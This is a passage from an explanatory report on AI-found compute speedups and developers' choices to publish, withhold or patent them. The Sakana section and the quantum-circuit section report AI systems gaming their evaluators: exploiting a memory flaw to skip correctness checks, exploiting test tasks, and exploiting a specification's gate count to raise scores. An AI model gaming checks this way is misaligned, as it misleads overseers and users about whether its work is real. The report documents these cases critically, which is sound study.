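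OpenAI writes that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helps find sources of imbalance and constantly tunes the rules, and that these improvements alone "dramatically reduced" the cost of serving its models. GPT-5.6 Sol also looked for steps that the chips could do in advance, skip or run in parallel during the forward pass, the calculation that predicts the next token of a text. OpenAI says the model rewrote production kernels autonomously.

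The load-balancing rules do a similar job to the scheduling rule that Google published, but no public copy of the load-balancing rules has been found. The 20% figure could mean that each GPU produces 20% more tokens per second, in which case the same traffic needs about 17% fewer GPU-hours. The reduction could be smaller if the figure means that each user's answer appears 20% faster.

Customers could not easily have detected the gain. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, more capable models are often slower to serve, but GPT-5.5 takes the same time per token as GPT-5.4. Customers who timed both models would have measured no difference, even if OpenAI had made its serving code much more efficient to keep GPT-5.5 as fast.

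OpenAI does not appear to have reported any AI-found cut in training time. Faster inference could still shorten training, because developers now train models partly by having them generate many answers and rewarding the good ones. How much OpenAI gains this way is unknown.

### Nvidia's attention kernels

Attention is a harder target than most of Meta's operations, because experts have already spent months tuning it for each generation of GPUs. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, a paper from Nvidia, let a coding agent work on an attention kernel for seven days without human help. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. (KernelEvolve, too, can use outside models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5, so a company can search for speedups without a leading language model of its own.)

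Chen and colleagues let the agent choose what information to look at and when to test its edits, whereas AlphaEvolve has a fixed program make these choices for the language model. They gave the agent programming manuals, the source code of FlashAttention-4 (the open-source attention kernel for Nvidia's newest chips), and an evaluator that gave a score of zero to any kernel that produced wrong answers. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. A supervising mechanism stepped in when the agent got stuck.

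The final kernel was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN, Nvidia's closed-source library. For attention that lets each word draw only on earlier words, as in most language models, the lead over cuDNN ranged from 0.4% to 3.5%. For attention that also draws on later words, differences on shorter texts were within measurement noise.

Chen and colleagues explain several of the agent's changes in enough detail for an expert to try them elsewhere. One change concerns registers, the chip's fastest storage. Each core of the GPU has 2,048 registers, shared among 16 groups of threads. FlashAttention-4 gives 192 to each of eight groups, 80 to each of four and 48 to each of the other four. The agent found that the groups with 80 were running out and spilling numbers into slower memory, so it changed the split to 184, 88 and 56. This made the second type of attention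 2.1% faster and had no measurable effect on the first.

The largest gain analysed came from removing a check in the kernel. The kernel used to test whether its running result needed rescaling and skip the step if it didn't, but the test forced threads to wait for one another. The agent made the kernel always rescale, multiplying by 1 where no change was needed. This added arithmetic but raised speed by 8.1% for the second type of attention.

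Chen and colleagues also tested whether the kernel performed well beyond the eight settings it had evolved on. Across 80 combinations of text length, batch size and attention type, it beat cuDNN in 68 and FlashAttention-4 in 74.

Chen and colleagues identify the exact version of each competing kernel and use a public timing script, so outsiders can reproduce the competitors' speeds. This is useful because those speeds affect the result. When Chen and colleagues used the cuDNN speeds printed in the FlashAttention-4 paper instead of their own measurements, their lead for the first type of attention rose to between 3.6% and 7.5%. Outsiders cannot time the new kernel themselves, since the paper does not announce its release.

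The paper also does not report that the kernel is used in production or that Nvidia has added it to cuDNN. The tests cover only the forward pass, but training also requires a backward pass to work out how the parameters should change.

### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

A week of work gained at most 3.5% over the best existing kernel, far less than Anthropic's best-known speedup figure. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. They estimate that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

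In a footnote, Favaro and Clark warn against treating the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If the starting code takes 52 minutes and the final version takes one, the speedup is 52-fold, but if an engineer had already cut the time to two minutes, the same final version would be only a twofold speedup. Developers have good reason to tune production code before an expensive training run, so an AI system usually starts from code closer to the two-minute version, as Nvidia's agent did.

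A second reason is that most speedups affect only part of a program. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here *p* is the share of the original running time that the improved part took, and *s* is the speedup of that part. If a part that takes half the time becomes 52 times as fast, the whole program becomes only 1.96 times as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before. Google's 23% kernel speedup saved only 1% overall for the same reason.

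The size of the training run also matters. A large run uses thousands of accelerators that have to exchange data and wait for one another, while code that trains a small model may involve little of this. A change that is harmless in a short test might also damage a large model late in training, so a developer needs time and chips to check it.

The test is better evidence about the models' abilities than about Anthropic's costs. Because the task stays the same, the rise from 3 to 52 times shows rapid progress at this kind of work if the evaluator is sound. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because Anthropic does not give the code, the hardware, the time limit or how many people the human estimate is based on.

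The essay gives no figure for any speedup in Anthropic's own training runs. The closest example it gives is a repair. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to one debugging setting in about two hours. Favaro and Clark estimate that this would have taken humans two to three days. They also report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Some of that code probably makes training faster, but this is an inference, and its effect on training time is not public.

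### Sakana AI's false speedups

On 20 February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) presented Sakana's system for writing kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. Language models translated PyTorch operations into CUDA and then improved the results over many rounds. In issue 401 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2025) describes a final stage that combined ideas from the best kernels. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch.

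Sakana had published kernels along with its claims, and readers began to run them. One X user measured a 3x slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speedup. Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher, traced the problem to a subtle error in Sakana's code, according to a TechCrunch report reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. By 24 February, four days after the paper's date, Clark had told his readers that some of the kernels were bogus.

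Sakana then published a correction, which the technology site Hackster placed above its original story, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company said its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluator that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and had also found ways to exploit the test tasks. Sakana tightened the evaluator, apologised and promised a revised paper. In a longer copy of the statement, in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanks the user main_horse, a reader, for testing the kernels and identifying the cheat.

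*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the test set that Meta used, describes a trick that fits Sakana's account. The evaluator runs a trusted program, then the new kernel, and compares their outputs. If the new kernel does nothing, its output memory may still hold the trusted program's answer. The kernel then passes and looks extremely fast because it has done no work. Other kernels in the lab's list call an existing library to do the task, or contain new CUDA code that never runs.

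Outsiders caught the error quickly because Sakana had released the code. If Sakana had published only the claimed speedup of 10 to 100 times, outsiders could have been suspicious, but they could not have found the exploit or shown that a particular kernel was slower. Sakana's own evaluator had approved the kernels, so the company might not have noticed the error for some time.

Sakana's claims were not tested in production, where a kernel that did nothing would soon ruin a model's answers and a false saving should show up in the number of chips a company needs. An error as large as Sakana's is therefore unlikely in the gains that Google, Meta and OpenAI report from production. Production use is less likely to reveal smaller errors, such as a 1% saving that is really 0.5%, or a flattering choice of baseline.

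Outsiders can sometimes rule out a claimed speedup without seeing the code, but they need to know the size of the calculation, the chip and the running time, not just a percentage. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. At the TPU v5p's peak of 459 trillion operations per second, this takes at least 0.3 milliseconds, so a kernel that finishes in 0.1 milliseconds on that chip must be skipping work.

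*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study, uses tasks hidden from the agents to measure how often they improve a proxy test score without improving the real result. It covers three frontier models and thousands of attempts, some of them on GPU kernels.

A kernel can pass the usual tests without exploiting them and still cause problems. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) deals with kernels whose results change with the number of requests a chip handles at once. Such a kernel may divide its work differently for a larger batch, which changes the rounding. The same question can then produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the chip is, even though each result may fall within the tolerance of an ordinary correctness test. If a developer publishes a kernel, outsiders can test it for faults like this, including ones the developer did not think to look for.

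### The disclosures compared

"None found" has the same meaning as in the table of Google's gains.

| Developer and claim | Figure | Method | Code | Data | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: production gains | Over 25% more training throughput; over 60% more inference throughput | Described in detail | None found for the full set of kernels | Production data withheld | None found |
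| Meta: convolution kernel | 1.62 times as fast as PyTorch's workaround on an H100 | Described in detail | Printed in full, with test script | Synthetic substitute | None found |
| OpenAI: serving code | Over 20% faster token generation with GPT-5.5's rules; "dramatically" lower costs with GPT-5.6 Sol | Described briefly | None found | None found | None found |
| Nvidia: attention kernel | Up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN; up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 | Described in detail | None found for the new kernel | Test settings given; timing script public | None found |
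| Anthropic: training-code test | About 52 times as fast as the starting code; no production figure | Described briefly | None found | None found | None found |
| Sakana AI: CUDA kernels | 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, later corrected | Described | Kernels released | Benchmark tasks | Readers found false speedups within days |

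## Publishing: internal review, delay and the reasons to release

Google DeepMind can make a speedup public through a research paper, a company announcement or a change to an open-source library. Papers must first pass an internal review, which the company reportedly made stricter in 2025. Code for a public library also needs a technical check, such as the human review of the encryption kernels.

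No developer appears to have published its reviewers' reasons for releasing or withholding an AI-found speedup.

### The rules at Google DeepMind

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, to protect its position in AI. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals before publishing, according to an Investing.com summary, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Some generative-AI papers that the company considered strategically sensitive also had to wait six months. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the restrictions particularly affected work that could expose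 weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques.

Some of the scientists said the company held back papers because they showed Google's models performing worse than others. It also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Neither kind of paper gives away a technique, so the review seems to have protected Google's reputation and relationships as well as its inventions. If reviewers treat efficiency work the same way, outsiders will hear about the successful searches and not the failed ones. Nobody has reported that this happened with AlphaEvolve.

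DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. It thus acknowledged that the policies were changing, and the accounts of seven insiders are a solid basis for a news story. But the text of the rules is not public, so outsiders don't know who decides that a paper is strategic or whether the rules also cover code released without a paper.

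No later change to the policy is publicly known. Nolan still described the 2025 version in August 2026, the same month that Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu.

Less is known about other developers. Anthropic wrote in its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish research that makes AI systems more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. It is unclear whether a faster kernel would count, or whether the policy still holds. We found no comparable account of the review process at OpenAI or Meta. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes a general trend of companies keeping private some research they might once have shared.

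### How much a six-month embargo explains

Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, about six weeks after the Financial Times story. The missing tiling heuristic looks like the kind of commercially valuable technique that the stricter review reportedly targets. But a six-month embargo starting with the announcement would have ended that November, and a year later no copy of the heuristic had turned up, so an embargo of that length can't be the whole explanation.

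It doesn't explain the scheduling rule either. Google had used the rule for more than a year before publishing it, and most of that time came before the Financial Times story. Google's habit of describing its infrastructure late is much older. It published a detailed paper on Borg in 2015, drawing on a decade of experience with the system.

Publication dates can sometimes rule out an embargo but not confirm one. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write rules for compilers. They worked with compiler code from the summer of 2025 and published in January 2026. That gap could reflect a six-month embargo or the ordinary time that experiments and writing take.

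Google's work on quantum algorithms is the opposite case. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) compares its search circuits with earlier methods, including one from September 2026. The preprint appeared on 6 November, according to Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026), so Google can't have held the finished comparison for six months. Either Google did not consider this work strategic or it has relaxed the rule since 2025.

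### Recruitment

Researchers build their reputations on published work, so a lab that lets them publish should find it easier to hire them. The data firm Zeki tracked research and advanced-engineering staff at ten companies. According to Nolan, Zeki found that DeepMind made 49% of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that DeepMind's hiring problems coincided with the tighter publication rules.

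This is weak evidence that the rules caused the fall. Current and former employees gave Fortune other reasons for the recent departures, including rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that have not yet gone public. Zeki also found that more people left DeepMind for Anthropic than for anywhere else. Anthropic had said it generally keeps capability research to itself, so it would have been an odd choice for people who mainly wanted freedom to publish.

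A lab can also credit its staff without releasing their code. The AlphaEvolve white paper names its authors and reports the 23% speedup from the tiling heuristic, so a future employer can read about the result without seeing the heuristic itself. Recruitment therefore gives labs a reason to publish something, but doesn't require them to publish everything.

### Corrections and improvements from outside

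After Sakana AI released its kernels, readers found false speedups that the company's own evaluator had missed, which was uncomfortable but useful. For a company, the benefit of discovering a large error in production code may far outweigh the embarrassment. This reason to release is weaker for a developer like Google, which can test a rule across its own machines and has many engineers to look for mistakes.

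Outsiders can also improve on the work that developers release. One problem in the quantum paper is simulating a light-sensitive molecule. Shirobokov and colleagues started from a method that outside researchers had published in February 2026 and improved in August. Google's agents reduced the resources it needs by a factor of about eight, and the original researchers can now use the result.

The exchange isn't always so even. Nvidia's agent started from the public source code of FlashAttention-4 and produced a faster kernel, but Nvidia published only a description of the changes. A company can learn from others' releases without releasing anything itself. This weakens the argument that a developer should publish to benefit from outside ideas, unless others would stop sharing with a company that never contributes.

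The quantum project provides some evidence on how useful shared results can be. Google ran independent teams of AI agents on each problem and let them exchange verified code and unproven ideas. Across the three scientific simulations, ideas passed between teams accounted for an average of 39% of the cost reduction, with a range of 13% to 63%. Shirobokov and colleagues caution that credit is often hard to separate. The teams were also not commercial rivals, and the 39% does not measure how much progress would have been lost to secrecy, because a team working alone might have found some of the same ideas later.

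### Public software, cloud sales and patents

Some discoveries are useful to Google only as part of software that everyone shares. In 2023 Google DeepMind published sorting routines found by AlphaDev, a system that searched for shorter sequences of machine instructions. DeepMind also added them to the C++ library of the open-source compiler LLVM. Programmers who use that library get the faster routines automatically.

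Keeping a private version would have made more work for Google. Chen and colleagues explain in the Magellan paper that Google's internal compiler closely follows the public version of LLVM. If Google kept a change to itself, its engineers would have to fit it into each new public version. Once code is in LLVM, other contributors help to maintain it. This is an inference from how open-source projects work, and Google has not given it as a reason.

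The encryption kernels could also help Google's cloud business. They run on TPUs, which Google rents out, and faster free software makes the chips more attractive to customers. The same reasoning applies to any kernel that customers might need, including ones for training neural networks. Google would therefore have a reason to release a general tiling heuristic too, although one tuned to Gemini's matrix sizes might do little for customers.

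AlphaEvolve is now a cloud product, which Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* in December 2025, at first as a private preview. Google DeepMind's May 2026 review lists the company's internal gains alongside customers' results, such as a roughly fourfold speedup for models at the chemistry and materials software company Schrödinger. Potential customers want to know that the tool saved Google money, and a figure is enough for that. Advertising therefore explains announcements that give only figures better than it explains the release of code.

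An announcement can block a later patent only on what it describes. The printed scheduling rule could therefore serve as a defensive publication, but the 23% figure could not, because it doesn't show how the tiling heuristic chooses its tiles. No developer appears to have given blocking patents as its reason for publishing an AI-found speedup.

### The quantum circuits of November 2026

Google released much more about its quantum algorithms than about any change to Gemini's training. The new programs are too large for today's quantum computers, and ordinary computers can't simulate most of them, so an evaluator can't run each candidate program and time it.

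Shirobokov and colleagues used mathematical proof instead. A researcher first wrote a specification, a precise statement of what the program had to do and how its use of computing resources would be counted. Agents running on Gemini 4 then wrote a program and a proof that it met the specification and stayed within a resource limit. Lean, software that checks proofs step by step, accepted or rejected the result. A separate verifier checked that the agents had not changed the specification to make their task easier.

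For most of the problems, the cost was

cost = number of qubits × number of T gates

where T gates are a type of operation that is expensive on error-corrected machines. The largest gain was in a routine for arcsin, the inverse of the sine function, which many quantum algorithms use to load numbers. The new version needs 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates, for a cost of about 370,000. The best published version cost more than 108 million, or over 290 times as much. A simulation for fusion research became 11.8 times cheaper and one of a drug-processing enzyme 2.5 times cheaper.

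Google put its Lean library, the specifications and the verified solutions on GitHub. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) notes that the figures are the company's own and that the announcement mentions no independent evaluation. The lack of independent evaluation matters less here than it does for Google's data centres, because anyone can check the released files in Lean without having to trust Google's machines, test data or agents.

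People still need to judge whether the specification asks for the right thing and which baseline to use. During the project, agents exploited the way a specification counted one type of gate, which improved the official score without improving the circuit, and the researchers had to rewrite the specification. For the enzyme, the team first updated the best published method with recent improvements made by other means, which roughly halved the resources it needed. Compared with the original published figure, the new circuit would have appeared to give about a fivefold reduction instead of 2.5-fold.

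The list of released material does not include the software that ran the agent teams. Outsiders can check and reuse the circuits, but they would have to build their own system to repeat the search.

A proof couldn't establish the 1% saving on Gemini's training in this way. But outsiders could have rented TPUs and timed the tiling heuristic if Google had published it, so the difficulty of checking doesn't explain why Google withheld the heuristic.

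The commercial stakes are a more plausible explanation. A rival can't save any money today with a circuit that no existing machine can run. Google also builds quantum computers, and more efficient algorithms will make those machines useful sooner. Even after these improvements, the simulations need more resources than the first error-corrected machines are likely to have.

Anthropic has made a similar choice. In October 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had found more efficient versions of eight quantum routines, and published the methods in a preprint with collaborators at Harvard, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready*. One circuit used about one-seventeenth as many resource-intensive operations as an earlier design, but 12% more qubits. Anthropic has not released the code from its test of training speedups.

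Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing another project like AlphaFold, its protein-structure system, as readily under the company's stricter rules. The quantum work is less important than AlphaFold, but its release shows that DeepMind still publishes some scientific results in full.

### Does openness depend on distance from training costs?

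The known cases only partly fit the idea that developers mainly want to keep the advantage of cheaper training to themselves. If that is their main aim, we would expect them to release discoveries that have little effect on training costs and withhold the rest.

| Discovery | Effect on the developer's own training costs | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum circuits (Google, 2026) | None | Specifications, programs and proofs |
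| Encryption kernels (Google, 2026) | None directly | Code for one of two schemes; prompts |
| Compiler rule for smaller programs (Google, 2026) | Little or none | Complete rule |
| Sorting routines (AlphaDev, 2023) | Little | Code in LLVM |
| Spanner compaction (Google, 2026) | Little or none | Figure only |
| Scheduling rule (Google, 2025) | Possibly indirect | New rule, without the old one |
| Matrix multiplication (AlphaTensor, 2022) | Potentially direct | Algorithms and code |
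| Tiling heuristic (Google, 2025) | 1% off Gemini's training time | Figures only |
| Training and serving code (DeepSeek, 2025) | Direct | Code |

The compiler rule is one of the best-documented AlphaEvolve results. It decides when a compiler should replace a call to a function with a copy of that function. Chen and colleagues print the whole rule, which is 143 lines long, while LLVM's human-written equivalent has 2,115. The rule reduced file size by an average of 8.79% across more than ten of Google's programs. This is probably the gain of "nearly 9%" in the May 2026 review, whose acknowledgements name several of the Magellan paper's authors. If so, Google had already published the code behind a figure that the review gives without a reference.

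Outsiders can test this rule better than they can test the scheduling rule, because they can compare it on their own programs with LLVM's old rule and the neural network that Google used for the same job, both of which are public. Chen and colleagues also report that when they asked for faster programs instead of smaller ones, two searches that started from scratch could not beat LLVM's rule, even after about a week in one case.

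AlphaTensor is harder to reconcile with the idea. Google DeepMind's *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* describes a system that found ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, such as 76 for a case where the best human method needed 80. Versions tuned to particular chips multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the commonly used algorithms on Nvidia's V100 and Google's own TPU v2. Faster matrix multiplication on a TPU bears directly on training costs, yet DeepMind published the work in Nature and put code on GitHub. However, the TPU v2 was already old, and DeepMind did not claim that Google trained its models this way. The paper also came out shortly before ChatGPT, when DeepMind was under much less commercial pressure.

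DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, is the clearest exception. In February 2025 it released kernels for attention and matrix multiplication, along with code that balances the load between GPUs. It did not present any of this code as found by AI, so the release is not evidence of how DeepSeek would treat an AI system's discovery. The release does show that a company competing to build leading models may give away code that makes its own training cheaper.

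Spanner is an exception in the other direction, because Google published only a percentage even though rules for merging database files have little to do with training. Google sells Spanner in competition with other databases, so the commercial value of a discovery may matter more than its connection to AI. It may also matter whether the software being improved was already public, as it was for the sorting routines, the compiler rule and some of the encryption kernels. Spanner and Borg are private systems.

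Google also publishes some of what it learns about TPU performance. For their second encryption scheme, Gorantala and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve made one operation about 1.3 times as fast on a TPU v5e, mainly by splitting a block of data into two smaller ones that made better use of the chip's registers. Engineers who write kernels for neural networks can also read this finding about tiling on Google's own hardware. Chen and colleagues also report early results on the XLA compiler. Google has withheld the particular rule it uses for Gemini, but not everything it knows about how to find one.

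Nine cases, most of them from one company, are too few to tell these explanations apart. The table also leaves out any discovery that a developer has never mentioned. If developers are most secretive about their largest training speedups, those cases would be the most likely to be missing, and the real link between secrecy and training costs would be stronger than it appears in the table.

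## Patenting an AI-found speedup

A patent lets a developer publish a speedup and still stop others from using it, in the United States normally until 20 years after the filing date. For Google to benefit from patenting one of AlphaEvolve's rules, four conditions must be met: the law must allow patents on that kind of rule, a human must have invented it, Google must apply in time, and Google must be able to detect when a rival uses it. Since late 2025, the US patent office has made the first condition easier to meet. The last is probably the hardest, because a rival would use the rule inside its own data centre.

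### Is a scheduling rule an abstract idea?

US law allows patents on new and useful processes, machines, manufactured goods and compositions of matter. The Supreme Court has excluded laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, and courts usually treat mathematics as an abstract idea. They apply a two-step test from *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014) to a patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what the patent covers. First they ask whether the claims are directed to an abstract idea. If so, they ask whether the claims add an "inventive concept" that makes them eligible for a patent, which requires more than running the idea on an ordinary computer.

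A patent claim to AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule as a bare formula would fail. A patent attorney would instead claim a process that reads what the job needs and what each machine has free, calculates the scores, and starts the job on the machine with the best score. The dispute would then be whether this process improves the computer system or only uses it to do calculations.

The leading case on machine learning also involved schedules. Recentive Analytics sued Fox over four patents on using machine learning to produce schedules and network maps for television broadcasts and live events, as Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries April 23, 2025* (2025) recounts. The district court found the patents ineligible and dismissed the case. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, agreed on 18 April 2025. Crouch (2025), in *"Do it on AI" claims are Abstract Ideas*,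 notes that the judges took some care to limit their ruling to patents that only apply generic machine learning to a new kind of data, without disclosing any improvement to the models. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December, according to its docket for *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025).

A claim to "using a language model to search for scheduling rules" could be challenged on the same ground. A claim to the discovered rule would not mention machine learning, because Borg places jobs by running seven lines of ordinary code, without a language model. Recentive therefore threatens patents on AI-run searches more than patents on what the searches find.

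The Federal Circuit followed Recentive again on 7 July 2026 in *Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc.* The case concerned a method in which a patient photographs an orthodontic aligner with a phone and a neural network estimates the gap between aligner and tooth. Dental Monitoring argued that the network needed special training on more than 1,000 images. The judges replied that training on particular data is part of how machine learning works. Dental Monitoring also hurt its case by writing in its patents that the network could come from a list of existing ones. The decision is nonprecedential, so it doesn't bind later panels.

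The judges in that case also held that doing a human's task faster or more efficiently doesn't make a method eligible. This doesn't necessarily rule out patenting a speedup, because they were comparing a computer with an orthodontist. A tiling heuristic makes a computer faster than it was before, and the Federal Circuit has accepted such improvements. In *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), for example, it upheld claims to a new kind of database table that made computers work better.

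The law firm Sterne Kessler recommends another 2016 case, *McRO v. Bandai Namco*, as a model for claims that survive. McRO had claimed specific rules for animating a character's lips from the order and timing of speech sounds. The rules worked differently from an animator's judgement and left others free to use different rule-based methods. A tiling heuristic is also a set of specific rules, and it changes how the chip carries out a multiplication. An opponent could still object that choosing tile sizes is only a calculation, so the claim should include the steps of copying the tiles into on-chip memory and multiplying them.

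### DeepMind's own test case

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) is currently more generous to patent applicants than the courts are, and a DeepMind application helped to change its practice. Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, reports that DeepMind filed the application in *Ex parte Desjardins* in January 2019. It describes a way to train one model on several tasks in turn. Networks often get worse at old tasks when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind's method adjusts the model's parameters for the new task while protecting performance on the earlier one.

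The patent office's appeal board had rejected the claims as abstract. On 26 September 2025, a review panel that included the office's director, John Squires, overturned that rejection, and on 4 November the office made the decision precedential. According to *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025), a memo to patent examiners, the panel agreed that the claims contained mathematics but found them eligible because, taken as a whole, they improved how the model itself operates. The benefits it credited included lower storage needs and a simpler system.

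A developer could argue that a 1% cut in training time is the same sort of benefit. But Kim also told examiners that an application must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled engineer to recognise the improvement, and that the claims must include the steps that produce it. An application can't simply assert the improvement. Google's published figures for the tiling heuristic would therefore not be nearly enough, and to get a patent Google would have to disclose how the heuristic picks its tiles.

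The appeal board soon applied *Desjardins* to other kinds of invention. In *Ex parte Carmody*, decided on 30 December 2025, the board found AI-based business methods eligible for patents, according to the law firm Fish & Richardson. However, the courts do not have to follow the patent office's view. The Federal Circuit relied on *Alice* and *Recentive* when it decided *Dental Monitoring*, seven months after Kim's memo. A developer could therefore obtain a patent from the office and lose it in the first lawsuit over it.

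The Desjardins decision did not by itself win DeepMind a patent because, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out, the panel left a separate rejection for obviousness in place. An invention can't be patented if it would be obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, and this could be a serious problem for AI-found speedups. Engineers already use programs to try many tile sizes, and examiners often treat finding the best value of a known variable as routine work. AlphaEvolve has been on sale to all Google's cloud customers since July 2026, so an examiner could argue that an ordinary engineer would simply have run the search.

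Google could reasonably reply that the new heuristic beat one written by its own experts by 23%, which suggests that the improvement was not obvious to them. It could also argue that, under US patent law, the way an invention was made does not count against it, so the use of an automated search should not matter in itself.

### A specific claim is easier to avoid

Specific claims do better in court but leave more room for rivals. Suppose Google had patented the exact scheduling formula, −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where *c* and *m* are the shares of a machine's free processors and memory that a job would take. A rival could replace the two mismatch terms with the square of a logarithm:

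score = −(c + m + (ln(m/c))²)

The new term is zero when the job matches the machine's proportions, and it grows as they diverge. For the four example machines used earlier to explain Google's rule, the new scores are −1.0, −2.5, −0.2 and −2.0, while Google's formula gives −3.0, −4.875, −2.2 and −4.0. Both rules rank the machines in the same order. The new rule might still infringe, because US courts sometimes extend a patent claim to close equivalents of what it describes.

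Google could make a broader claim covering any score that penalises a mismatch between processors and memory. But engineers were trying to avoid stranded resources long before AlphaEvolve, so an examiner would be more likely to reject it as old or obvious.

European law leads to a similar result under different rules. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", but the European Patent Office grants patents on software that solves a technical problem. A tiling heuristic designed around a chip's memory fits that approach fairly well. A matrix multiplication algorithm that reduces the number of steps fits less well if it isn't designed for particular hardware.

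### Who invented a rule that no engineer thought of?

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a human can be an inventor. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole inventor, so the court did not have to decide how much a human must contribute when an AI system helps. The USPTO issued guidance on that question in February 2024, then withdrew and replaced it on 28 November 2025. Rich and Borella (2025), writing on the blog Patent Docs, argue that the law did not change between the two versions, and that a new administration is telling examiners to read the same court decisions more favourably to applicants.

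The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the same inventorship test to all inventions, made with or without AI. The inventor must have conceived the invention, meaning they had a specific solution in mind, "not just a general goal or research plan". They must have known every element of the claim so clearly that building the invention would take only ordinary skill, without extensive research or experimentation.

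AlphaEvolve's tiling heuristic seems to fail this test. Google's engineers wanted a faster kernel and had a plan for finding one, but as far as the white paper shows, none of them had the winning heuristic in mind before AlphaEvolve found it through a long series of automated experiments.

The argument for naming a human inventor rests on the USPTO's description of AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment. Inventors may use other people's ideas and services without making those people co-inventors, and the office applies the same principle to AI-generated ideas. Courts also look at whether an inventor can describe the invention precisely. An engineer can do that after reading the winning code, testing it and working out why it is fast. On this view, the engineer conceives the heuristic when they form a complete picture of it, even though a language model wrote the code.

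By this argument, an engineer who reads a colleague's finished design and can describe it precisely would wrongly count as its inventor. The USPTO still requires that the human "conceived the claimed invention", and calling the AI system a tool does not show that anyone did. Similarly, the office's comments on plant patents say that a person who only notices that a plant is new and reproduces it has not invented it. This is only an analogy, because that rule comes from separate wording in the law on plants.

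Engineers who develop the result further have a better claim to be inventors. If Google's engineers turned AlphaEvolve's suggestions for compilers into a working strategy of their own, they could reasonably name themselves as its inventors. Each joint inventor must make a significant contribution and do more than explain what the field already knows. Building AlphaEvolve would probably not make its developers inventors of every rule it finds.

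Examiners are unlikely to question whether a person conceived the rule, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. A rival sued for infringement would have good reason to question it. AlphaEvolve stores its candidate programs with their scores, so Google's own records could show that a language model wrote the decisive lines of code. If a court found that no human had conceived the rule, Google could not save the patent by correcting the list of inventors.

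The European Patent Office also requires a human inventor, and its board of appeal confirmed this in Thaler's case in 2021. The office does not check whether the named person made the invention. Filing first in a country that accepts an AI inventor would not help in the US, because the USPTO refuses to recognise the earlier filing date of a foreign application that names an AI system as the sole inventor.

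### How long can a developer wait?

US law gives inventors one year to apply for a patent after they publish an invention. Google published the scheduling rule in a white paper in May 2025, so it would have had until May 2026 to file in the US. Europe has no general grace period, so Google would have had to apply there before the white paper came out. The figures for the tiling heuristic should not have triggered either deadline, since Google did not publish the heuristic itself.

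Secret use can also start the time limit for filing a patent application, at least in the US. An inventor can't get a patent after putting the invention on sale too early, even if the buyer learned nothing about how it works. In *Helsinn v. Teva* (2019), a drug company had contracted to supply a medicine at a particular dose and asked its marketing partner to keep the dose confidential. The Supreme Court held that a confidential sale like this still counted as putting the invention on sale.

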